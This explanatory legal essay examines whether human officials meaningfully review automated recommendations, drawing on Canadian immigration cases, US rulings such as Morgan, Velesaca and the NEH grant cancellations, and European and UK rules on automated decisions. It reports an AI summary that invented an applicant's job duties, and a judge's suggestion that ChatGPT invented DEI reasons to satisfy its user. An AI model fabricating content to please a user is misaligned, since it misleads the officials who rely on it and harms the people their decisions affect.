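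The approach also does less for an applicant who made no clear argument for the reasons to answer, like a benefits claimant who only ticked boxes. Applicants who win usually get a fresh decision by another officer, which may be no more thoughtful than the first. Andrew Koltun, an Ontario immigration lawyer, told The Canadian Press (2026) that after one client won, the second refusal copied the reasons from the first and repeated its error. The client went back to the court, which received more than 28,000 immigration cases in 2025, up from about 6,400 in 2020. Some lawyers blame technology for part of the increase, but IRCC denies this and points to record numbers of decisions and a shortage of admission places.

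The public also learns little about the software from judicial review. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes from *Mehrara* that a department need not disclose more unless the reasons themselves suggest that it used technology in a way that could make the decision unreasonable or unfair. Applicants therefore need evidence of the software's influence before they can obtain the records that might contain it. The article recommends that critics use access-to-information requests and seek changes to the law.

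### Invented duties and a phantom quotation

A 2026 refusal letter did contain such a sign. Dr Adé, a researcher with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, had applied for permanent residence. The letter listed "wiring and assembling control circuits" among her duties, according to Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, which quotes the *Toronto Star*'s report. A disclaimer said that IRCC had used generative AI to help process the application, that an officer had verified all the generated content, and that the AI had not made or recommended the decision. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported that her lawyer asked how any human being could have read that description and believed it matched his client.

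The disclaimer doesn't help IRCC much. IRCC refused Adé because her job did not match the work experience she claimed, but the job IRCC described was invented. An officer who relied on that description made a basic factual error, even if she drew her own conclusion from it. Under the approach in *Khosravi*, Adé could make a strong case by comparing her application with the letter. Her case would have been much harder to make if the software had only omitted one of her real duties.

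IRCC told New Canadian Media that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application. The minister's press secretary told The Canadian Press that AI tools generate summaries for officers. The two statements are compatible only if summarising the evidence is not part of deciding, and Adé's letter shows how hard the two can be to separate.

On 3 November 2026 the Federal Court dealt with an invented quotation without deciding where it came from. In *Horvath*, a tribunal had taken away a man's refugee status after learning of a harassment conviction in Hungary. The main issue was whether harassment was a "serious" crime. The tribunal quoted the Federal Court as saying that Canadian courts had consistently held that it was, but *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that the quotation appears in none of the court's judgments. Justice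 Grant said that a missing reference to a real case would not have mattered. But the invented quotation answered the main issue, and he sent the case back because of this and other errors.

Nobody in *Horvath* argued that AI was responsible. The man's own lawyer thinks the tribunal member misunderstood the case law and was careless, and the tribunal tells its members not to use AI in their decisions. Judging the reasons alone can be useful, as it let Grant set the decision aside without settling whether AI was responsible. But that question was left open, so the tribunal learned nothing from the ruling about whether it has a problem with AI.

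### The separate triage system

A fettering claim against IRCC's machine-learning triage is more promising than one against Chinook because the triage system, unlike Chinook, classifies applicants. The department has used machine learning since 2018 to sort applications and detect risk, according to Digital Watch's *Canada’s IRCC sets AI strategy for immigration services*. Its system can approve an applicant's eligibility automatically, but only an officer can refuse.

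The law firm BCF (2024) asks whether classifying a file as complex is itself a form of recommendation. The Canadian Press reports that, under IRCC's 2026 AI strategy, the department's tools can recommend options but never recommend refusal. But officers who know that a tool clears straightforward files may be warier of a file it has not cleared. Ziaie Moayyed argues that a high-risk flag encourages officers to look for reasons to refuse. The department replies that its tools are mainly rules-based and work under human oversight, and that officers assess every application fairly.

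The Chinook rulings do not settle this dispute, and the court in *Mehrara* expressly left open the possibility that risk indicators would require a fuller record. Applicants will struggle to bring a case that could settle it. Yameena Ansari, another immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that applicants have no formal way to challenge a triage label, and that the records they can obtain contain no simple note of whether triage affected them. A University of Toronto study found applicants on Reddit comparing bank balances and processing times to guess what had happened to their files.

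Better reasons would not settle whether a label had influenced an officer, because the label could make her suspicious of an application and she could still write a sound refusal. IRCC could test for this influence by giving officers matched applications with different labels and comparing their refusal rates, but an applicant with a single refusal letter could not run such a test.

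## What have United States courts made of officials who adopt a tool's output?

The US Supreme Court held in 1936 that an official must consider the evidence before deciding, and in 1941 that courts should not normally ask how the official considered it. A claimant who suspects rubber-stamping therefore has a right that is hard to enforce. Claimants have found some ways around this, mostly by proving what officials did rather than what they thought.

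### The *Morgan* cases

Both rulings came from one dispute over the Kansas City stockyards. The Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum fees that market agencies could charge for buying and selling livestock, and a statute required him to hold a full hearing first. The agencies alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and knew the case only from talking to his department's employees. A lower court struck out this allegation. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court restored it and held that the Secretary's own account of his procedure was not conclusive. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear," meaning that the decision-maker must consider the evidence and arguments. Assistants could still sift and analyse the evidence first.

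The Secretary then had to testify. He said he had dipped into the bulky record to get its drift, read the agencies' briefs at home and discussed the proposed findings with his staff. He described the order as his own independent reaction to the findings of the department's livestock specialists. A benefits officer could say much the same about her program's recommendations. The U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether the Secretary's review was enough. It struck down the order in *Morgan v. United States* (1938) because the agencies had never had a fair chance to learn what the government was proposing and answer it.

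The dispute returned to the Court in 1941, after the Secretary had again answered questions at trial about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. The Court said he should never have been questioned about this. Nobody may question a judge about how they reached a judgment, and the Court thought officials deserved similar respect.

In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court explained when judges may question officials about how they reached a decision. The Secretary of Transportation had approved a motorway through a Memphis park without making formal findings. The Court said that if an official records findings at the time, a claimant must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before anyone can question the official. Without findings, questioning the official may be the only way to review the decision.

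A benefits claimant can therefore try to prove what the officer had in front of her, when she signed and what her managers told her, but can't normally ask her what she thought of the hospital letter. An office can also easily narrow the second exception by having software write a paragraph of findings for every refusal. Each file would then contain an explanation from the time of the decision, so the claimant would probably have to show bad faith.

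### *Velesaca* and the detention risk tool

Statistics can show how officials decide without anyone having to question them. In a 2020 case about immigration detention in New York, statistics were enough to overcome an official's sworn denial.

Under the statute in this case, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) *may* detain someone it has arrested and wants to deport, or *may* release them on bond of at least $1,500 or on conditions. To be released, the person has to satisfy an officer that they are not dangerous and will attend later hearings. ICE did not dispute that the statute requires an individual decision.

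ICE began using a computerised risk assessment in 2013 to help its officers decide whether to detain or release people. The plaintiffs in *Velesaca v. Decker* (Hellerstein, 2020) said that the tool could originally recommend release without bond, release on bond or detention, or refer the case to a supervisor. They said that ICE removed the bond recommendation in 2015 and the release recommendation in mid-2017, leaving detention as the only outcome it could recommend. Judge Hellerstein did not settle the details, but said that the tool "seems to have been modified" to recommend bail and release less often.

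David Hausman, a doctoral candidate in political science, analysed ICE data from a freedom of information lawsuit. He compared the New York office's decisions before and after 6 June 2017, both overall and for people the tool rated low for both danger and flight risk.

| Group | Period | Released | Given bond | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 16% | 13% | About 71% |
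| Everyone | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | Under 2% | Under 0.1% | About 98% |
| Low risk | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 40% | 7% | 53% |
| Low risk | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 | 3% | 1% | 96% |

The later period included 322 low-risk people. At the old rate, about 151 of them would have received release or bond. Only 12 did.

ICE argued that it mostly arrested people with criminal histories. In the 2019 fiscal year, 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests involved a conviction or a pending charge. Hellerstein answered that ICE had not claimed that this changed sharply around 2017, and that the evidence showed it arresting more people with no criminal background. The low-risk figures also help to answer the argument, because they compare people whom ICE's own tool rated low-risk. According to a later brief by the plaintiffs' lawyers, NYCLU (2020), the 2017 revision made the tool classify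 significantly more people as risks. If that is right, the people it still rated low-risk were probably safer on average than before, which makes the fall in releases even harder to explain.

The government also pointed out that officers were departing from the tool's recommendations more often. This did not explain the sharp fall in releases, since officers who ignore a tool may still be following a fixed policy.

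A deputy director of the New York office swore that the office had no such policy and reviewed each person individually. Hellerstein held that the agency "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". He cited earlier cases in which courts had inferred a policy from a series of decisions. In one, a regulator claimed to have departed from its schedule of fines in only 8 of more than 300 cases. In another, two ICE offices had refused every parole application for eight months, although ICE had previously granted more than 90%.

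The 1941 *Morgan* ruling does not block this method, because nobody has to ask an officer what she was thinking. The method also helped the plaintiffs avoid a statute that stops courts from reviewing ICE's discretionary judgment about any one detainee. The agreement-rate calculation for the benefits officer required knowing how often an attentive officer would disagree with the program, but Hausman could use the same office's past decisions as his baseline.

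The plaintiffs in *Velesaca* argued that ICE officers were applying an unannounced policy of detaining almost everyone, and the altered tool was supporting evidence. The ruling therefore concerned de facto fettering by a policy rather than deference to software. Such a policy would have been just as unlawful without the tool. Hellerstein's ruling was also preliminary, finding only that the plaintiffs were likely to prove the policy existed.

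Hellerstein's order, which he first issued on 31 March 2020, barred the New York office from applying release practices "more stringent or more onerous" than those before 6 June 2017. It did not cover anyone whose bond application an immigration judge had already heard. ICE had to report the names of the people it had arrested and identify which of them had received such a hearing. Hellerstein refused to make ICE give disability a particular weight because he had no evidence that officers were ignoring it. The order did not require ICE to restore the tool's old options or to release anyone.

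The order proved hard to enforce. That December, NYCLU told the court that ICE was still using the tool as revised in 2017, and that ICE's witness had testified that the agency had not even identified a policy to change. The parties settled in 2022. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the plaintiffs' lawyers then found that the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* reports that they returned to court in March 2025 and won another order. A court that orders officers to consider each case may need new statistics to find out whether they have done so.

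### The foreign students' records

In spring 2025 the US government terminated thousands of foreign students' records in SEVIS, its database of people with legal student status. The Department of Homeland Security had compared about 1.3 million student records with a police database. According to the American Institute of Physics page *Student Criminal Alien Initiative*, this produced about 16,000 matches, which fell to about 6,400 after staff removed false ones. A team of 10 to 20 employees ran the comparison, Bloomberg Tax reports, and the State Department used the results to revoke more than 3,000 visas.

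One list of 734 students included a Mr Patel, whom police had charged with reckless driving in 2018, although the charge was later dropped. Mshale's *The US government has a new policy* (2025) reports that a Homeland Security official replied, "Please terminate all in SEVIS," within 24 hours of receiving the list. Even working through the night, the official would have had less than two minutes for each student.

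At the *Patel v. Lyons evidentiary hearing* (2025) in Washington, Judge Ana Reyes summed up the process as one email saying "here are the people" and another saying "get rid of them all". A senior official, Andre Watson, testified that "each record was scrutinized based on the criminal history", according to WBHM's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students*. Reyes was sceptical, but the removal of some 9,600 matches gives Watson's account a little support, since it suggests that staff did some checking. However, staff could confirm that a police record belonged to a particular student without considering whether a dropped driving charge was reason to remove him from the system.

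The notices made it hard for students to respond. Four students in Michigan who had never been charged with a crime in the United States received a stock reason that a records check had identified them "and/or" that they had lost their visas. Ms Bushireddy, whose case came before the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, could only guess that the "criminal record" in her notice meant a shoplifting charge dismissed two years earlier. The stockyard agencies had won in 1938 on a similar complaint, that nobody had told them what they had to answer.

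A California judge noted, in a ruling that Reason describes, that most courts that ruled early thought the students were likely to win. But the students' claims did not depend on proving that nobody had considered them individually. In *Liu v. Noem* (2025), for example, the plaintiff told the federal district court in New Hampshire that the government had denied him due process and breached the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside official action that is arbitrary or contrary to law. Students also argued that a regulation limits the grounds on which the government can end their status, and that a police database match is not one of them. That argument could succeed even if an official had spent a week on each name. Reyes's inference from the 24-hour reply was a comment at a hearing, and the early wins do not establish that a fast mass approval is unlawful in itself.

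The government restored the records in late April 2025. It had not resumed the terminations when AIP wrote *Developments following reactivations*, although the State Department revoked about 8,000 student visas over the year.

### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The humanities grants case has much better evidence of how officials used a tool. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency whose chairperson awards grants after advice from a council. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 grantees received letters cancelling awards worth over $100 million in total. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon (2026) used emails, spreadsheets and testimony to reconstruct what had happened.

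NEH staff first rated grants by their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Two men from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the president's office, then took over. One of them, Justin Fox, wanted to find more grants to cancel among those staff had marked "not applicable". He put the short project descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no with a brief explanation in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither man read the grant applications.

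ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes and for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences. It answered no for a project in which veterans and others in West Texas would read war literature. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have been inventing reasons to satisfy Fox. The "no" answers are some evidence against this, and the wording of the question may be enough to explain the "yes" answers, since a great many humanities projects relate "at all" to somebody's culture or identity.

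Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations into the spreadsheets he sent to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman. McDonald did not know where the explanations had come from. He asked DOGE to spare projects with no DEI component, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and his colleague rejected the request. DOGE staff then wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside NEH.

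McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider". McMahon, who called his name on the letters "a fig leaf", did not accept this, partly because of his email and partly because he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not.

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grantees on three grounds. DOGE had no statutory power to cancel the grants. The cancellations violated the First Amendment by penalising views and a perceived association with the previous administration. They also violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by sorting projects according to race, religion, sex and similar characteristics. The grantees had also argued that cancelling grants en masse without individual consideration was arbitrary under the APA. McMahon did not decide that claim, because the grantees had already won the same relief and it was unclear whether her court could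 hear it. The lack of individual consideration was therefore important evidence, but not a legal ground for her ruling.

The first ground is close to acting under dictation. Like the housing minister in *Lavender*, McDonald let someone else's view settle a matter that a statute had assigned to him. But McMahon asked whether DOGE had the power to decide, not whether McDonald had thought hard enough. This ground would have been much weaker if he had read the list, agreed with it and sent the letters himself, even if he had relied entirely on ChatGPT's one-line explanations. This ground would not help the benefits claimant, whose officer has the power to refuse and signs the refusal herself.

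The equal protection ruling could help her more. McMahon held that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they become the government's own "for constitutional purposes". If a program marked claimants down for their race, a benefits office could not defend itself by blaming the program. The office might also argue that if the output is its own, no outsider made the decision. But a statute may give a power to a particular officer, and the government's output is not necessarily that officer's judgment.

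The grantees needed evidence from outside the official file to prove any of this. The government first produced 27 documents as the record of the decision. As in *Overton Park*, the record lacked an explanation, since none of the documents showed how the grants had been chosen. In December 2025 McMahon ordered the government to produce the rest and allowed the grantees to seek more evidence. About 3,700 more documents followed, and the grantees' lawyers questioned Fox, his colleague and McDonald under oath. The new evidence changed the result. In July 2025, before the grantees had it, McMahon had found that they were not likely to succeed in showing that DOGE had exceeded its powers.

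The government appealed on 6 July 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

### Nevada's drafted appeal decisions

In 2024 Nevada's unemployment agency planned a more orderly process than Fox's, which was crude enough to leave obvious traces. Google software would draft decisions in unemployment benefit appeals from hearing transcripts, and a human referee would sign or revise each draft. Only a referee who disagreed with the draft would have to explain why.

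Unlike the benefits officer who sees only "recommend refusal", a referee who has held the hearing has heard the claimant, which largely satisfies the 1936 *Morgan* ruling. The draft would also supply findings, so a claimant who wanted to question the referee would probably need a strong showing of bad faith.

Under the duty to explain disagreement, a referee would record her own reasoning only when she rejected the software's draft. If she signed the draft, a claimant would find only the software's reasoning in the file. Disagreeing would also take more work than agreeing, as it did for the Home Office caseworkers who wanted to approve a red-rated visa application.

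A claimant could use the method from *Velesaca* and compare how often referees ruled for workers before and after the drafts were introduced. A sharp fall among similar appeals would be good evidence that the drafts had changed the referees' decisions, though not that the new decisions were worse. But if the software had learned to reproduce workers' past success rate, that rate might not change even if every referee adopted the drafts without reading them.

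## How does data protection law tell a real human decision from a token one?

European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone, which gives organisations a reason to put a person at the end of the process. Regulators and courts have had to decide when that person's involvement is real. Like the administrative courts, they worry about rubber-stamping, but their test covers companies as well as public bodies, and regulators expect organisations to be able to show what their reviewers did.

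### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives refusing a social benefit as an example of a legal effect. The GDPR has applied since 2018, but the idea is older. In 1978 France barred its courts from relying on automated processing alone for any decision that involved assessing someone's behaviour, and a 1995 EU directive turned this into a general right not to be subject to automated individual decisions.

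There are three exceptions. An organisation may decide automatically if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. A benefits office would usually need the third, so it would need existing or new legislation that authorises its automated decisions.

The word "solely" leaves an obvious way around the rule. A benefits office could pay somebody to press "refuse" whenever the program recommended it, then argue that a human had taken part in every decision. The EU's data protection authorities rejected this argument in joint guidelines in 2017. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes the guidelines' warning that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". Oversight has to be "meaningful,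 rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Sales suggested almost the same check for British officials.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens explains that the requirement to consider all the relevant data can extend to information the program never used, such as something the person adds later. A reviewer might notice that a misplaced comma has made a payment look fraudulent, or that a warehouse worker clocked in late because of a dentist's appointment. If reviewers are not free to consider such facts, the decision may still be solely automated. The benefits program has no field for hospital stays, so on this view the officer must be able to read the claimant's letter and act on it.

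The Dutch authority also recognised that a reviewer may have the power to disagree and still not use it. In one of its examples, software rates a job applicant's leadership at nine on the basis of a cover letter. The interviewer thinks the applicant lacks leadership, but starts to doubt her judgement because she has only her experience to set against a number. The authority also listed workload and routine among the things that can make a review meaningless. It published the final guidance in July 2025, after hearing from companies, experts and others, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

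### SCHUFA and the score that settles the outcome

The guidelines concentrate on the person who reviews the software's output, but in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the output itself. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments and passes the scores to lenders. SCHUFA did not make the lending decisions, so the court had to decide whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

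The court held that a credit score could itself count as an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person, according to the law firm Michalsons. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the court relied on the German court's description of what lenders did, which was to refuse applicants "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes this to mean that human involvement at the banks made no difference, because the banks nearly always followed the score. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects.

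In *SCHUFA*, the pattern of agreement determined the legal status of the scores. It therefore mattered much more than it did in *Folau*, where the minister's record of signing every draft was not enough to show how he had decided one man's case.

Why a person agrees with a score may not matter either. A bank employee who reads every application carefully, but refuses people with low scores because she finds the scores persuasive, could be said to draw strongly on them, just like a colleague who reads nothing. If she were a public official, an Australian court applying *Asiamet* would probably accept her approach, since officials may take advice and give it weight. If European courts apply "draws strongly" literally, Article 22 covers some decisions that nobody rubber-stamped. They may not go that far, because the SCHUFA court worked from a general description of lending and did not examine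 how individual bank staff reached their decisions.

The court did not put a number on "almost all", but it used the phrase to describe what happened after a low score, so an overall agreement rate is the wrong figure to compare it with. Suppose a benefits program recommends approving 800 claims and refusing 200. One officer follows all 200 refusals but also refuses 80 of the claims the program would have approved. Another follows all 800 approvals but also approves 80 of the claims it would have refused. Both agree with the program 92% of the time, but the first officer follows every recommendation to refuse, while the second follows only 60% of them, too few to count as "almost all cases".

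### Uber's reviewers

Eight months before SCHUFA, a Dutch court had to assess Uber's human reviewers. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost them much of their income, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The drivers asked how it had decided. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions, so it mattered whether humans had really taken part. Uber relied on staff who were supposed to have checked the software's findings.

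The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this on 4 April 2023, overturning a lower court that had accepted the reviews. It found that they were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", the barristers' chambers Fountain Court (2023) reports. According to the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber had wrongly refused three of the drivers' four requests for information, but this had not been sufficiently shown for the fourth.

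The ruling for the drivers required Uber to disclose the factors behind the decisions and, in aggregate, how much weight each carried, but it did not restore their accounts. A district court later found that Uber had not complied for two drivers, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by the drivers' union ADCU.

Mehrara, the Canadian applicant who sought the software's records, would have wanted a right of this kind. But it has a similar problem, because a person must first establish that the decision was solely automated, and the best evidence of that may be in the records they are asking for. People who can establish it have been in a stronger position since February 2025, when the EU court held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. Rijo notes that a company can no longer refuse simply by claiming a trade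 secret and must submit that claim to a regulator or court.

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other automatic deactivations between 2018 and 2022. This decision is less useful for judging token reviews, because the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by the French regulator, CNIL. Uber is appealing and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. If Uber proves that people reviewed these deactivations, the appeal court may have to decide whether the reviews were any better than the ones in 2023.

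### Why these cases matter to public bodies

Article 22 doesn't distinguish between a bank and a benefits office, and refusing a benefit has a plainer legal effect than deactivating an account. The SCHUFA ruling refers to contracts, and a benefits claimant has no contract with the office, so her lawyer would have to argue that the same reasoning applies. That is a good argument, because she can't take her claim to another benefits office, while a borrower with a low score can at least try a lender that uses a different agency.

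In 2024 the Dutch government asked the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, for advice on its own tools for selecting tax returns and benefit applications. The authority replied in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). According to the government's summary of the advice, selecting people by risk needs no specific legislation if any consequences for them begin only after meaningful human involvement. The authority's letter to the tax administration, *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, set further conditions, including investigating the risk of discrimination beforehand and checking for it periodically.

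A Dutch member of parliament then asked whether the EU's interpretation was stricter than the authority's, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025). The authority's advice is that a proper review after the selection keeps the process outside Article 22, but under SCHUFA the score may already be a decision, whatever happens next. The two are consistent if a reviewer who is really involved does not "draw strongly" on the score. But then an official who studies each file and nearly always finds the program right would be hard to classify.

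In July 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, published a checklist for them on human intervention, according to DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026). The EU AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, points out that other public-sector rules will often still require human review and transparency for decisions outside Article 22.

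### The UK's definition

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part. From 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, in which software evaluates a person from their data. If Parliament approves, ministers may also make regulations that declare certain arrangements meaningful or not meaningful, so a government could try to settle whether a caseworker's sign-off counts.

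The same section of the Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The benefits officer had 200 such opportunities in a day, so her refusals would not be automated under this test even if she read nothing. They might all be automated under the ordinary test.

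The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, set out what it thinks "meaningful" requires in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making. This is draft guidance, on which consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and it will inform a statutory code of practice. According to the ICO, the human involved should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
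- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

The ICO wants reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision they make about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The review has to happen before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should record how the human was involved.

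The last criterion is less clear than its Dutch counterpart. If a program bases its recommendation on a count of missed appointments, an officer could check the appointment record and say she had considered the data "on which the decision was based", without opening the letter about the hospital. The Dutch draft avoids this problem by asking whether reviewers can consider circumstances that the algorithm ignores. A British claimant would have to argue that "the decision" means the officer's final refusal, which should have been based on the letter too.

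The ICO also says that designing or building a system does not count as human involvement, because designers do their work before the system decides anything about a particular person. In *Ealing*, by contrast, the Court of Appeal thought the Audit Commission had made the important choices by adopting weights and writing a rule. However, if a shop decides which payment cards to accept and a machine rejects the rest, the ICO regards this as the shop's decision. A fixed savings limit for a benefit looks similar. But a program that uses a claimant's history to assess whether she is likely to be honest is making a judgment about her, however carefully the managers chose its weights.

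### One process, two kinds of decision

The ICO found many token reviews when it examined recruitment software. *Meaningful human involvement* reports that hiring managers concentrated on the highest scores and were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates lower down. This suggested that the tools did more than support decisions, although most employers believed that was all they did, since managers looked at the scores and selected candidates by hand.

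In one case study, the tool rates candidates red, amber or green and shows the manager their answers. The manager has been trained to review every score. She reads the green candidates' answers, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she has rubber-stamped the red rejections, which makes them solely automated. The decisions on the successful candidates were made by a human.

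This resembles the Home Office's old visa tool and makes de facto fettering easier to describe. The claimant only has to show that the manager gave their application no real thought, not that the whole process was automated or that she had a policy of following the tool. Having trained the manager doesn't help the employer, because the ICO compared what she did with what she was trained to do.

But the case study gives as fact what a real candidate would have to find out. The ICO could examine how employers worked, while a rejected applicant knows only the outcome. The ICO also based some of its conclusions on how managers were *likely* to behave when they had many applications. That may justify telling employers to change their processes, but a court would want more evidence before finding that a manager had not considered a particular applicant.

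### Proof and consequences

In judicial review, the burden of proof is on the claimant. Under the GDPR's general principle of accountability, by contrast, an organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the regulation's basic principles. The ICO criticised employers because they "could not consistently demonstrate" how they had stopped managers relying too heavily on scores.

A regulator may therefore count missing records against an office, even though they can protect it in judicial review. This helps claimants less when they go to court themselves, as the fourth Uber driver found.

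Both kinds of law concern the individual decision, but data protection law lets a claimant prove more of her case from general facts about the office. Four of the ICO's five criteria depend largely on how the office organises its work. The office's manuals, staff permissions and training records could show that no officer had the authority to alter a recommendation or understood what the program did. Only the last criterion, on considering the relevant data, always requires evidence about the individual file.

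Successful claimants gain different things under different laws. In judicial review, a court can set the decision aside but does not have to. In the EU, a solely automated decision with significant effects is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK, such a decision is usually lawful if the organisation provides safeguards, which must include giving people information about the decision and letting them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the UK's change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

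So to establish a breach, a British claimant who proves that the officer's review was a token must also show that the safeguards were missing. They may well have been, because an office that believed its officers were deciding would have had no reason to tell anyone about automated decisions. But it probably had an ordinary appeal procedure, which might provide some of the safeguards the law requires.

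The rules are stricter for sensitive information such as health data. A significant decision that relies even partly on such data may not be solely automated unless the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data involved, or there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Files such as disability claims with medical reports are the least suited to a two-minute review, and a token review of them is the most likely to make the decision unlawful.

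The EU may relax Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to turn it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal was still pending in August 2026, according to the trade news site PPC Land (*Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026). California has also made rules on automated decision-making, and their main duties begin on 1 January 2027.

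### The benefits officer under both tests

Suppose the office's logs show that the officer opened 150 of her 200 claims before refusing them, and refused the other 50 without opening them, having seen only "recommend refusal". Those 50 refusals would probably fail under both kinds of law. She gave the claims no genuine consideration, and her involvement was not meaningful because she considered none of the relevant data.

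The other 150 are harder, and the two tests can produce different results. The table shows the likely results under English judicial review and the UK's data protection rules, assuming the statute gives the officer discretion.

| What the officer did | Judicial review | Data protection |
|---|---|---|
| Signed without opening the claim | Unlawful | Solely automated |
| Read the claim, but had orders to follow the program | Unlawful, because her discretion was fettered | Solely automated, because she could not alter the result |
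| Read the claim and made up her own mind, with no training in how the program works | Probably lawful | Uncertain |
| Applied her managers' fixed savings limit and refused to consider exceptions | Unlawful, because her discretion was fettered | Possibly outside the rules, because humans set the limit |

The ICO's test is hard to apply to the untrained officer. She hardly needs to know how the program works if she reads the claim and forms a view before looking at the recommendation, but if she looks at the recommendation first, she needs to know when to distrust it. The ICO describes its criteria as things the human should do and says the list is not exhaustive, so a court might not treat failure to meet one of them as decisive. Administrative law has no separate rule about training, but an officer who doesn't know that the program ignores hospital stays is more likely to miss one.

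The savings limit shows the opposite problem. A claimant with savings just over the limit may have a good reason for an exception, such as money set aside for a funeral. The office has fettered its discretion if it refuses to consider her reason. But the rules on automated decisions may not protect her, because no software has evaluated her as a person.

Once the office realises that its officer has been signing claims without reading them, it has two ways to comply with UK data protection law. The ICO told employers that they must either ensure meaningful human involvement in every decision or accept that they are automating decisions and provide the safeguards. If a proper review takes ten minutes, reviewing 200 claims takes about 33 hours, or a day's work for just over four officers. If the office automates instead, and one claimant in ten asks for a human review that takes half an hour,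 the reviews take ten hours.

Automating would save the office 23 hours. The 20 people who asked for human intervention would get more attention than before, but the other 180 would get none, and many of them might not know they could ask. PPC Land reports that in a survey by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five people did not know they had a right to human intervention. The office would also still need a power to automate. If its statute requires an officer to decide each claim, the data protection safeguards do not change that, and all 200 claimants could argue that nobody with the power to refuse their claims had done so.

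## How often do officials depart from recommendations, and what changes that?

Where researchers or officials have given a figure, staff usually depart from a tool's result in about one case in 20, or fewer. Such low rates don't prove rubber-stamping, because they don't show how many of the results were wrong, and in one Colorado office the scores hardly affected staff. Under the *SCHUFA* ruling, though, low rates might still bring a score within Article 22.

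### Three reports of 95% agreement or more

Poland's job centres used a profiling tool from 2014 to 2019. A caseworker interviewed each unemployed person and entered answers to 16 questions, and the software took eight more answers from existing records. It added up points and recommended one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could get. People in profile III could get hardly any. Caseworkers could choose a different profile, but researchers found that they corrected fewer than 4% of the recommended profiles.

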